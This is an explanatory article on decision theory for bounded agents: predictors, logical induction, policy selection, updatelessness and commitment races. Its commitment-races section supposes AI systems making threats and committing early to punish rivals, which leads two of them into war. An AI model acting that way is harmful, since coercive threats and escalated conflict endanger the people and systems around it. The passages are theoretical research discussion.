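1. If *N* is large enough, ZFC proves within the limit that the agent takes one box if and only if Peano Arithmetic proves that it does.
2. Suppose the agent takes one box. Peano Arithmetic then proves this, and the predictor finds the proof and fills the opaque box. ZFC can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if the agent takes one box, it gets $1,000,000".
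3. The agent looks for $1,001,000 first. If it found a proof that some action yields that much, it would take that action. But the predictor would have foreseen the action, so the payoff would be smaller and ZFC would have proved something false. Assuming that ZFC is sound, there is no such proof.
4. The agent looks for $1,000,000 next. It can't find a proof that taking both boxes yields this, for the same reason as in step 3. It does find the proof from step 2, so it takes one box.
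5. The predictor proves that the agent takes one box, and the agent gets $1,000,000.

A larger budget helps this agent. If *N* is too small for the proof in step 2, the agent takes both boxes, the predictor foresees it, and the agent gets only $1,000.

#### When the predictor has the stronger axioms

Now the predictor's search is limited, so the lemma applies to the predictor. Whatever it predicts, Peano Arithmetic proves that it makes that prediction, and ZFC proves this fact about Peano Arithmetic.

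1. Suppose the predictor fills the box. Peano Arithmetic proves that the box is full, and therefore that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. The agent finds this proof on its first search and takes both.
2. Suppose the predictor leaves the box empty. Peano Arithmetic proves that the box is empty. Since it is sound, the agent finds no proof that either action yields $1,001,000 or $1,000,000. On its third search it finds a proof that taking both boxes yields $1,000, and it takes both.
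3. The agent therefore takes both boxes in either case. ZFC can prove this in a few lines, without settling which case is the real one.
4. The predictor finds that proof and leaves the box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

The agent's search is infinitely longer than the predictor's, but the predictor can still foresee its result.

#### Computing power and strength of axioms

Stronger axioms and greater computing power give the agent different kinds of knowledge about the predictor. With the stronger axioms, the agent can't calculate the prediction, but it can prove that the prediction will be right, so it knows that the box will be full if it takes only that box. With the longer search, the agent can calculate the prediction, but it doesn't know that the prediction had to match its choice, because Peano Arithmetic can't prove that what ZFC proves is true.

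Because the two cases differ in both respects, they don't show what a larger budget does on its own. Another version of the problem keeps the axioms fixed. The agent uses Peano Arithmetic, and the predictor uses Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. The predictor fills the opaque box if it can prove, within a time limit, that the agent takes only one box.

If the agent can search for much longer than the predictor, it calculates the prediction and takes both boxes, as before. Suppose instead it can search for only a small fraction of the predictor's time. If it takes one box after such a short search, there is a short proof that it does so, and the predictor has time to find that proof. The agent can work this out, and it finds no proof of a higher payoff, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. This argument is informal. Only the agent's budget differs between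 the two cases, and the larger budget earns it $999,000 less. The budget can also be too small, because the agent needs enough time to find the argument for taking one box.

### Naming a number from 0 to 10

The same weakness affects bargaining. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a game between a human and an updateless agent that can simulate her perfectly. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise neither gets anything. Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to Slepnev, though Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, believes he came up with it first.

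The human doesn't know how the agent works in detail, but she knows that it will predict her number correctly. She can therefore work out its best reply to anything she writes:

| Human writes | Agent's best reply | Human gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 7 | 3 | $7 | $3 |
| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |
| 10 | Any number | $10 or nothing | Nothing |

She writes 9, the largest number that still gives the agent a reason to cooperate. If she wrote 10, the agent would get nothing whatever it did, so she couldn't rely on it to write 0. The agent sees that she will write 9, so it writes 1.

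Writing 9 would be reckless against an opponent who couldn't predict her, because that opponent might write 5 in the hope of an even split, and both would then get nothing. She can safely demand so much because the agent can predict her. Soares and Fallenstein call it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent in this way.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post, reduces the game to numbers from 0 to 3, with a payout only if the sum is 3 or less. The choices that matter are 1 and 2:

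| | Other writes 1 | Other writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Write 1** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Write 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Readers of the post objected that this isn't really a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the best reply to a 2 is a 1. The game is closer to Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who is certain that the other won't swerve has to swerve to avoid a crash, so one reader remarked that an all-knowing player, such as God, would lose.

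The human can gain by writing 2 even if the agent's predictions are imperfect. In the smaller game, writing 1 always earns her $1. Writing 2 earns her $2 if the agent foresees it and writes 1, and nothing if the agent writes 2. So she should write 2 whenever the agent has a better than even chance of foreseeing it.

Several readers compared the human's position to a commitment. The outcome would be the same if she showed the agent her number and then left the room. Others replied that she hadn't committed to anything and had only predicted how the agent would respond. Both descriptions fit, since the agent will adjust to her number and she knows the agent can't influence her choice.

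One reader suggested that the agent could do better by rewriting itself to always write 9, regardless of what it predicts the human will write. This would work only if she knew about the change before she chose. Otherwise, both would write 9 and get nothing.

### Players too small to count

Game theorists had found a similar effect in the 1980s in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players meet for exactly 100 rounds with Critch's payoffs. If both cooperate throughout, each gets 200. If one defects only in the last round while the other still cooperates, the defector gets 201.

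This single point is enough to prevent cooperation between players who can reason without limit. No rounds follow round 100, so both defect in it. Both can foresee this and know that nothing they do in round 99 will change it, so they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect throughout and each ends up with 100 points.

To gain the extra point, a player has to know when the last round has arrived. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that cooperation can survive if the players' memories are too small to keep track of this. He modelled each player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the machine's move and, together with the opponent's move, its next state. According to Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), if both automata have at least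 two states but fewer states than there are rounds, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by switching to another automaton of the permitted size.

A two-state automaton can cooperate until its opponent defects and then defect for the rest of the game. To exploit it in a 100-round game, an opponent has to cooperate 99 times and then defect, which takes 100 states, one for each round. A smaller automaton that meets only cooperation must return to a state it has already been in, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. It therefore either defects before that first repeat or never defects.

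An automaton comes out ahead only if it first defects in round 100, and automata with fewer than 100 states can't time a defection for that round. One that first defects in round 60 gains 1 point in that round but gets at most 1 instead of 2 in each of the remaining 40, so it loses 39 points overall. One that first defects in round 99 gains 1 point and then loses 1 in the last round.

Players who can't count to the last round treat the game as if it had no end. Aaronson stresses that both players must lack the memory to count the rounds, and that each must know this about the other. Otherwise one of them might fear that the other will defect in the last round, and defect first. As in Drescher's problem, the benefit of a small budget depends on what others know about it. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) cites Neyman's result as a case in which agents behave morally because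 they lack computing resources.

Some cooperation is possible even between automata with more states than there are rounds. Joseph Halpern's survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* reports that, roughly speaking, Neyman's result applies to games of *n* rounds between automata with *n*^(1/*k*) to *n*^*k* states. If mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points a round, there is an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3 − 1/*k*. With *n* = 100 and *k* = 2, that would mean 10 to 10,000 states and an average above 2.5. In these equilibria, the players start with a short series of random moves that both have to remember, which takes up memory they could otherwise use for counting rounds.

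Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1994 that if both automata in an n-round prisoner's dilemma have enough memory, meaning at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ states, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. For 100 rounds, that is about 6 × 10²⁹ states.

### Charging for memory

Halpern and Pass doubt that Neyman's model explains why people cooperate in such games, because the equilibria for larger automata are so elaborate. They use their model of costly computation, lowering a player's payoff for using memory instead of limiting memory. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each −3. If only one player defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets −5.

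The strategy tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The players see that move before they choose, so the strategy needs no memory. The best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2 points but requires the player to keep track of the round number. If the penalty for keeping track exceeds the value of the gain, the player does better with tit for tat.

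In Halpern and Pass's model, a reward in round *m* is worth δᵐ times its face value, where δ is between 0.5 and 1, so the extra 2 points in round *N* are worth 2δᴺ. They prove that if the game has more than two rounds and the penalty for using memory is at least 2δᴺ, both players using tit for tat is an equilibrium. With δ = 0.95, the penalty has to be at least about 1.2 points in a 10-round game but only about 0.012 in a 100-round game. For any positive penalty, however small, tit for tat is an equilibrium if the game is long enough.

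Defecting at random would also avoid the charge, but the expected loss is greater than the expected gain. Without memory, a player who might defect in the last round is at least as likely to defect earlier, and tit for tat then punishes the defection.

If using memory lowers only one player's payoff, that player still plays tit for tat. The other cooperates until the last round and then defects, getting 5 in that round while the first player gets −5. More memory therefore benefits a player whose opponent can't respond to it. Cooperation breaks down when both players can count the rounds and each expects the other to use that ability. In Drescher's problem, the agent loses even if it alone has the extra power, because the predictor knows about that power and acts on that knowledge before the agent chooses.

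Halpern and Pass suggest an experiment to test whether the effort of counting rounds explains why people cooperate. Players would see a counter showing the number of rounds remaining. If they then behaved differently, keeping count had probably taken effort. Halpern and Pass note that competitive swimmers use counters that show how many laps are left.

### When extra power helps its owner

Knowing that an opponent has a faster computer doesn't always help. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) studies a game in which Alice sends Bob a whole number and Bob wins if he finds its prime factors. Standard game theory predicts that Bob always wins. In the paper's model, a player's payoff shrinks by a constant factor with each step of computation. A player with a faster computer loses less while computing, just as a more patient player would.

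Fortnow and Santhanam prove that Bob always wins if there is a fast method that factors numbers on average, and that otherwise there are equilibria in which Alice gets the large payoff. The result assumes that each player's discount rate is within a fixed power of the other's. Bob's computing power helps him because it lets him do something he otherwise couldn't. Drescher's agent could take one box or two without any calculation, so its extra power only gives it a reason to choose differently, which the predictor can anticipate.

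Their model also covers a contest in which the player who names the largest whole number wins all the money. Under standard theory, this game has no equilibrium, because any number can be beaten. When computing time reduces the payoff, the game has an equilibrium in which both players spend so long producing enormous numbers that the prize is worth almost nothing to either.

### Is the problem a fair test?

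Some decision theorists think Drescher's problem shows a flaw in the agent, and others think it unfairly penalises a particular kind of program. Most of this debate took place on the online forum LessWrong, whose index page *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists one post entirely about fairness.

By one standard, a problem is fair if the payoff depends only on what the agent does, or would do, and not on how it decides. A test would be unfair if it rewarded only agents who chose the alphabetically first option because it came first. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, because the predictor cares only about how many boxes the agent takes.

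Drescher's problem is harder to classify. The predictor still responds only to the agent's choice, but it is too weak to predict every program. It can easily recognise a simple program that takes one box, but it might fail to recognise a complicated one that does the same, and leave the opaque box empty. Two agents that would make the same choice could then get different payoffs because of how they are built. Slepnev has defined several classes of fair problems using idealised devices such as halting oracles, but Drescher's problem doesn't fit any of them. Slepnev hasn't found a satisfactory definition of fairness for ordinary programs.

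Defenders of the problem reply that a test is worth passing if it resembles something agents will face, and people do bargain with opponents they only partly understand, as the number-naming game illustrates. Critics also suspect that doing well on this problem means doing worse on others. Defenders see no reason why an agent couldn't identify which kind of problem it faces and apply the decision theory that does well there. But identifying the problem also takes reasoning, and a weak predictor would have to foresee how that reasoning ends.

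Another defence relies on a long series of these problems, in which the predictor is a logical inductor that learns from earlier rounds. After enough rounds, it can predict the agent's choices without analysing the agent's code. Only the agent's pattern of choices then matters, so the problem is fair by the usual standard. But an agent that expects no more problems of this kind has a reason to take both boxes, because it has no future rounds to influence. If the predictor can foresee this, the argument begins to resemble the one against cooperation in the 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

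The problem doesn't require a perfect predictor, which weakens another objection from some critics, that no real predictor is perfect. Soares and Fallenstein consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the opponent makes the same choice as the agent 90 per cent of the time. With their payoffs, which are the same as Critch's, cooperating earns 1.8 on average and defecting earns 1.2.

Even if the problem is unfair, the agent earns $999,000 less than a simpler program would. Fairness matters for judging a decision theory, but someone choosing a program to face the predictor would do better to send the simpler one.

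### Is it right to take both boxes?

In the formal model, the losing agent can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so the agent can't rule out that the prediction has nothing to do with its choice. Taking both boxes could then be right, as it would be if a coin toss had decided what went into the opaque box.

However, the agent proves that taking one box would yield nothing, and doesn't prove that it would yield $1,000,000. If the agent were only unsure whether the prediction depended on its choice, one would expect it to prove neither. The version with fixed axioms also counts against this defence. There, the agent with the short search has no more reason to trust the predictor's axioms than the agent with the long search, yet it takes one box because it only needs to know that the predictor will find a certain proof.

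An agent that uses probabilities might still take both boxes, even if it regards the predictor's axioms as very likely to be consistent. When it considers taking both, it might treat that action as evidence that the axioms are inconsistent. It could then expect $1,001,000, on the assumption that the predictor had wrongly filled the box. The designer of one such agent acknowledged this risk and had no proof that the agent would avoid it. The Troll Bridge agent makes a similar mistake when it treats crossing the bridge as a sign that its own proof system is inconsistent.

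### Calculating the prediction and acting on it

Drescher's problem is consistent, though some readers thought it contradicts itself by assuming that the prediction depends on the agent's choice and then letting the agent treat the prediction as fixed. The predictor expects the agent to take both boxes, the agent does so, and the agent's simulation of the predictor gives the right answer. The objection does show that running the simulation need not settle the agent's choice, since an agent could learn what the predictor does and still take one box.

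On this view, the agent's mistake is to act on the calculation. If it also proved that any agent that acts on a long calculation of the prediction ends up with $1,000, it could discard the result and take one box. If the predictor could foresee this, the box would be full. The agents in the formal model can't do this, because they have to act on the best payoff they can prove and have no rule for setting aside a correct proof when using it would earn them less.

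In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, the harmful information comes from observation rather than computing power. A researcher who can predict a wealthy trading agent's behaviour has a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. The agent can stop the virus by paying $100 million, and the researcher will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. An agent that treats the release as a fixed fact will pay once the virus is out, because $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus. If the agent were certain to refuse, she would never release it and the agent would lose nothing.

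An agent that uses causal decision theory with policy selection refuses to pay, because it chooses its responses before it learns what has happened. But Soares and Fallenstein show that it can still end up paying $100 million if the researcher obtained its original code before it could modify itself. The agent treats the copy that the researcher studies as separate from itself, so it sees no benefit in committing to refuse, and the researcher can predict this from the original code.

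## Deciding early how much later reasoning should count

An agent that wants to ignore a harmful calculation has to decide to do so before the result can influence it. Several decision theorists therefore propose that an agent think briefly, choose a rule for using the results of longer thought, and then keep to that rule. It is hard to know how long to think before choosing the rule. Slepnev found a version of Newcomb's problem in which only the timing can go wrong.

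### A predictor that stops after N steps

In Slepnev's limited predictor problem, the predictor runs the agent's program for *N* steps. If the agent answers within that time, the predictor knows its choice. Otherwise, the predictor assumes that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. A program that immediately takes one box gets $1,000,000, while one that reaches the same answer after *N* + 1 steps gets nothing.

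To prove that taking one box is better, an agent that acts on proofs must also prove that it will finish in time. Slepnev adapted an earlier agent of his that has no fixed proof limit. The earlier agent finds a payoff for each action and then searches much further for proofs that it won't take one of them. The new agent looks for statements of the form "if I do *a* and finish within *g*(*L*) steps, I get *u*", where *L* is the length of the longest proof it relies on and *g*(*L*) is an upper limit on how long the whole procedure takes. The agent takes its chosen action within that limit, which makes both parts of the premise true.

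This agent takes one box whenever *N* is larger than *g*(*L*). If *L* is 1,000 characters and the second search covers proofs of up to 10ᴸ characters, *g*(*L*) is something like 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. *N* can be even larger and still be easy to write down. A programmer can define a tower of four tens, 10^(10^(10^10)), in a dozen characters, so a proof about the predictor's program can stay short even though the predictor runs for longer than the agent needs.

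The agent fails if *N* is random, meaning that *N* has no description much shorter than its own digits. Suppose *N* has 1,000 binary digits. The predictor's code has to contain all of them, and any proof about the predictor has to include that code, so the proof is more than 1,000 bits long. An agent that tries every string in order of length must first try more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ shorter strings. That is more than *N*, so the predictor has stopped by then. The same happens with any large random *N*, because the search time and *N* both grow exponentially with the number of digits. So no exhaustive proof search can solve the problem, though a program that takes one box without searching can.

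Slepnev concluded that a program can control its running time just as it controls its answer. It could waste time on purpose, or run for an even number of steps, if it could prove that doing so led to a better outcome. The limited predictor never penalises an agent for giving the same answer sooner, so the agent only has to stop early enough. But agents usually need their later reasoning for something, and in those cases they have to decide in advance which results to act on.

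### Prices for unproved statements

To decide this early, an agent needs beliefs about calculations it hasn't finished. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that produces such beliefs by running an imaginary stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false. The share's price on day *n* is the program's probability for the statement that day, so 75 cents means 75 per cent. Meanwhile, a slow process adds proved theorems to a list. On day *n*, the list might contain everything that Peano Arithmetic can prove in at most *n* characters.

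Traders buy and sell shares at the posted prices. Each trader is a strategy that a program can compute in time polynomial in *n*, meaning at most some fixed power of *n*. A trader may use *n*² or *n*¹⁰ steps on day *n*, but not 2ⁿ.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues calculate these gains and losses by valuing the trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that the theorems listed so far don't rule out. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem appears on the list, the trader might lose everything it has paid. Afterwards, each new share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader's gains grow by 50 cents a day without limit.

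A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose Peano Arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader spends $5 on ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one set of shares must be worth $10, so the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could repeat the purchase forever.

The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader of this kind can exploit them, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such prices. One obstacle was self-reference, as in a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying at 49 cents to selling at 50, no price would balance its orders. The definition therefore requires orders to change continuously with the price, so at some price in between the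 trader neither buys nor sells.

The prices must therefore reflect any pattern a trader could spot and profit from, often long before there is a proof. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as *n* grows.

Each statement's price also converges. Suppose a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high price, making at least 20 cents each time without ever risking more than 40. The criterion rules out unlimited profit from limited risk, so the swings must eventually die down. The limiting prices form a consistent set of probabilities. Provable statements go to $1, refutable ones go to $0, and statements that the axioms can't settle end up in between.

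Although the beliefs converge, an extra day of computing can make them worse, and the price of a true statement can fall for a while before it rises. The known bounds on how long convergence takes are poor. The method also uses computing time inefficiently and has no way to choose what to think about. For an agent that wants to decide early, the most serious limitation is the lack of guarantees about early prices.

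### Choosing a policy first and an action later

An agent that simply acts on its latest prices is in the same position as Drescher's agent. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists this as the second of its obstacles, under the name "no updatelessness for computations". Demski's proposal in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* is to use the inductor twice:

1. Run it for *f*(*n*) steps, where *f*(*n*) is much smaller than *n*. The logarithm of *n* is one possibility.
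2. Use these early prices to choose a policy, which is a program that takes later prices as input and returns an action.
3. Run the inductor for *n* steps and do what the policy says.

One policy is "take the action with the highest expected payoff according to the later prices", which is what an ordinary agent does. Another is "take one box whatever the later prices are". The early prices can't predict the later ones in detail, but they only have to rank the policies by expected payoff. Their rankings become accurate over a long series of similar problems with growing *n*, in which the agent sometimes tries a policy at random.

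In earlier designs, random trials showed only what an action does when nobody expects it, as with the job applicant whose interviewer can't foresee a random theft. *Predictable Exploration*, an earlier post in which Demski sketched the two-stage design, avoids this by having the short run of the inductor generate the random choice. The short run can't predict the choice, but another player with more computing time can, so the agent learns what happens when others predict its policy.

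#### A weaker predictor

Suppose the agent can run the inductor for a billion steps and the predictor can run it for a million. The agent chooses its policy after 10,000 steps. The predictor has time to repeat those steps and see which policy the agent picked. A policy of taking one box therefore leads to a full box, and the early prices come to reflect this. By the end of its billion steps, the agent knows what the box contains, but it still follows its policy and takes one box.

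The best policy depends on how the predictor decides what to put in the box. If it fills the box whenever it is at least 95 per cent sure that the agent will take one box, the agent can take one box just over 95 per cent of the time and both boxes otherwise, for an average of about $1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, each percentage point added to the agent's chance of taking both boxes loses it $10,000 and gains it $10, so the agent should always take one box.

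#### A bet on a digit of π

The other test is counterfactual mugging with a "logical coin". A reliable predictor looks up a digit of π that is hard to compute. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If the digit is odd, the predictor pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been even. Before working out the digit, the agent gives each case a probability of one half. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $450, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent knows the digit is even, paying just loses $100.

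An agent that chooses its policy before it can compute the digit pays. If it has computed the digit by then and found it to be even, it refuses. Suppose that computing the digit takes 100 million steps and the other numbers are as before:

| Steps before choosing a policy | Weaker predictor | Bet on an even digit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Unreliable beliefs, any policy possible | Unreliable beliefs, any policy possible |
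| 10,000 | One box, $1,000,000 | Pays |
| 10 million | Both boxes, $1,000 | Pays |
| 500 million | Both boxes, $1,000 | Refuses |

In the third row, the agent has already simulated the predictor when it chooses a policy, so it treats the contents of the box as settled. The point at which more reasoning starts to hurt the agent differs between the two problems. In both cases it depends on someone else's computing power or on how hard a particular calculation is, and the agent may not know either.

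An agent can have harmful knowledge from the start. Demski imagines a robot whose creator built it to plant flowers and switched it on only after checking that it would. The robot dislikes planting flowers but prefers it to never having existed, so it chooses to plant if it picks a policy before working out that it exists. But if its axioms describe the robot itself, or it already has sense data, it knows too much at the first step, and no choice of *f* makes it decide early enough.

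#### Why a short proof search can't do the same

Choosing a policy after a short search probably fails for a proof-searching agent, as a comment under *Predictable Exploration* explains. The agent would have to choose early enough that the predictor could still prove what it does, but late enough to have checked that the predictor reaches no false conclusions. Bounded versions of Löb's theorem make it very unlikely that any proof length meets both conditions. A suitable window of time probably does exist for a logical inductor, because it can come to trust a stronger system from that system's record, without proving that the predictor is sound.

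### What can go wrong with an early choice

Demski called policy selection a "dirty hack", mainly because nothing in the theory determines *f*. A slower-growing *f* lets the agent handle weaker predictors and digits that are easier to compute, but the agent takes longer to reach sensible policies and commits to odder bets. For example, a predictor could offer the same $100 bet on whether 91 is prime, and an agent that chose its policy before it could factorise 91 might pay for the sake of a world in which arithmetic is different. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that pays even when the digit is fairly easy to compute will also sometimes pay in cases like this.

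In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked why the agent shouldn't run the inductor for *f*(*f*(*n*)) steps to decide how to use the beliefs it will have after *f*(*n*). *Predictable Exploration* had already considered such a hierarchy and found the same problem at its lowest level, since the designer still has to choose the earliest stage that can influence the agent's decisions. Troll Bridge also remains unsolved, because a slower-growing *f* only delays the agent's refusal to cross.

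The agent is also stuck with a policy that it chose in near ignorance. A clever policy might keep looking for better ones and imitate them, but nothing guarantees that the agent will pick such a policy. Wei Dai's second version of updateless decision theory tries to reduce this problem by letting the agent decide how long to think before it chooses, on the reasoning that deciding early can't hurt if one of the options is to decide later. According to *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski's follow-up, this works only if the early beliefs are at least good enough to indicate how bad they are, and logical inductors give essentially no such assurance when they have run only briefly.

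*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the related question of when an agent would keep its own design if it could change it. Earlier work on this question used agents that had to prove their actions safe, and Löb's theorem was an obstacle. The paper instead sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several kinds of updateless agent. Such results could show that an agent won't abandon its policy later, but not that it chose the policy well.

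### Learning against keeping to the plan

In 2024 Martín Soto argued that the difficulty of choosing *f* comes from a more general problem. Information lets an agent fit its action to the facts, which is the benefit that Good's theorem describes, but it also makes the action depend on those facts, and others can exploit that dependence. For example, an agent that lets the digit of π influence its choice can no longer collect the $1,000 when the digit is odd, because the predictor knows it would have refused to pay if the digit had been even.

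Soto argues that an agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, because the same problem applies to that decision. If the agent uses everything it has learned to decide which facts to ignore, its choice still depends on all of them. If it doesn't, it is following a rule it fixed beforehand.

He allows an exception for an agent that knows exactly when a fact will be useful. If the digit's only use were to answer a quiz show question, the agent could plan to compute it there and disregard it everywhere else. Usually, though, an agent can't list the situations it will face, or even the facts it might learn.

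Yudkowsky, who devised a forerunner of updateless decision theory, objected that Soto had made updateless agents sound afraid of knowledge. He argued that an updateless agent never has to stay ignorant, because it can respond to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Learning a fact could harm it only if another agent made itself worse off to punish it for knowing that fact. Soto agreed that describing this as fear was a caricature. He meant a trade-off between letting an action depend on a fact and keeping the action independent of it, and he thinks no rule can settle this without relying on the agent's early beliefs.

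The digit bet partly supports both of them. The agent can compute the digit and still pay, as Yudkowsky says. But whether it should pay depends on how likely it thought the bet was, and how it weighed the two cases, before it knew anything. Suppose the predictor comes back every week with the same even digit. A fully updateless agent pays $100 each time, or $5,200 a year, to benefit itself in a world it can now prove doesn't exist.

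Some people who find this absurd look for a compromise. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, an index page for one such approach, describes agents that let some of their early probabilities change without updating on everything they learn. The idea dates from 2023, Demski defended it in 2024, and another proposal, *Geometric UDT*, followed in November 2025. Soto thinks this kind of compromise doesn't remove the trade-off and mostly helps to find partial commitments that look safe on present knowledge. Another line of research, unpublished when he wrote, aimed to show that an updateless agent can do well in the long run with manageable computation. It assumes that the world contains few facts that are harmful to learn.

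### Commitment races

The trade-off in these artificial bets also arises whenever two parties bargain. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will itself give in to any credible threat unless its reputation matters more. If two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

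Moving "first" here means committing before working out what the other agent will do, regardless of who acts earlier in time. Thinking about a rival can therefore leave an agent worse off even if the rival hasn't acted yet, since an agent that foresees a firm demand will adjust to it. The human who wrote 9 against a perfect predictor gained because the predictor foresaw the 9 and adjusted to it. An agent that understands this danger has a reason to commit before it thinks about its rival at all.

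If both agents reason like this, both can lose. In the smaller number-naming game, writing 1 always earns 1, while writing 2 earns 2 unless both players do it, in which case they get nothing. Suppose each player, after thinking briefly, sees a 60 per cent chance that the other will write 1. Committing to 2 then has an expected payoff of 1.2, so both commit to 2 and get nothing, though neither has miscalculated. They might have avoided this by thinking about each other for longer, but each expected to lose by doing so.

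In a larger example from Kokotajlo, two AI systems each commit early on, as a defense, to punishing anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, which is a standard formula for a fair split. The other uses a different formula, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, each finds the other's demands unacceptable, and they go to war.

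Kokotajlo answers the objection that nobody would be so stupid by saying that agents under this pressure commit before they are as wise as they will later become. Threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people, but people can't bind themselves as easily as a program that can alter its own code. Kokotajlo recalls that when he first read about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad he'd had no way to make the resolution binding. He presented the argument tentatively in 2019. It still rests on simple models, and there is no recorded case of two AI systems behaving this way.

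Updateless agents are especially exposed to this problem. An updateless agent has an advantage over an opponent who simply responds to what others do, but *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes two updateless agents as entering "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each wants to choose a complete policy for dealing with the other, which is harder than choosing a single action, and wants to do it with less thought. An agent that goes back to its early beliefs can cooperate with other versions of itself because they all started from those beliefs, but it can't rely on this with a stranger, who started from different ones.

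### Making demands unprofitable

Yudkowsky thinks only badly designed agents get into such races. Suppose two players can share $10, and one demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if the other refuses. Yudkowsky considers $5 fair, so he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The player demanding $6 would then average slightly less than $5, and would have done better to ask for $5. The same method works for any demand above $5. If the demand were $9, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/9.

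Committing earlier doesn't help the other player, because the policy doesn't depend on when the demand was made. Yudkowsky averages about $3.33 with this policy when the other player demands $6, whereas someone who always accepted that demand would keep $4. The loss is worthwhile if it stops people from making such demands.

The policy also does fairly well when the other player sincerely believes that $6 is fair. The deal then falls through about one time in six, which is wasteful but much better than Kokotajlo's war. However, a player who committed to demanding $6 before learning of the policy will keep demanding it, and both players lose as a result. This is the main objection to such policies from Anthony DiGiovanni, who studies conflict between AI systems. The policies make it irrational to threaten an agent known to use them, but an agent that commits early doesn't yet know its opponent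 uses one, and may have had good reason to expect opponents to give way.

Kokotajlo largely agreed with Yudkowsky about agents that deserve to be called rational, but he worries that people may build other kinds. An AI system could pick up textbook game theory, which recommends the best response to whatever the opponent does, and get caught in a race before it learns better. He suggests that such a system should postpone thinking about what particular adversaries might do until it has adopted a good way of bargaining. Meanwhile, it could keep studying mathematics and the theory of cooperation. This would replace a single cut-off time with an order for thinking about topics, but the system would have to recognise the dangerous topics without exploring them.

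Wei Dai was less hopeful than either of them. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and doubted that it had a good solution, even in theory. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one game, and Dai didn't know how to turn this into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know either. He had been describing properties that a solution ought to have.

### Where the two sides disagree

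The disagreement is only about whether capable agents that start from different beliefs will end up with compatible policies. Nobody in this debate believes that agents must literally avoid information, and nobody has a general procedure for deciding which information to act on.

Yudkowsky expects the agents' policies to converge. He is suspicious of any argument that two highly intelligent agents must both lose, or that the one with less computing power should win, and takes such a conclusion as a reason to look for a better theory. Soto sees no mechanism that would make the policies converge. As agents learn more game theory, their rivals become more sophisticated too, so the number of difficult cases may not shrink. He put the chance that most superintelligent systems would converge on the same clear approach below 50 per cent.

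In the number-naming example, if each player had given only a 40 per cent chance that the other would write 1, committing to 2 would have had an expected payoff of 0.8, and neither would have done it. Races are therefore dangerous when agents expect others to back down, and much less so when they expect resistance. A proof that a wide range of early beliefs leads to compatible policies would favour Yudkowsky, but nobody has produced one. Soto hasn't shown that the problem is insoluble either, and says so. On present evidence, Soto's view is the safer assumption for anyone designing an agent, because Yudkowsky's policy covers only one kind of offer and nobody has yet worked out a general version.

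### Commitments that limit the damage

Recent work mostly tries to make a clash less harmful without settling who is right. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally claimed that an agent can protect itself simply by committing before it simulates its rival. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and withdrew that part. The remaining claim is that a suitable rule can stop a slight overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

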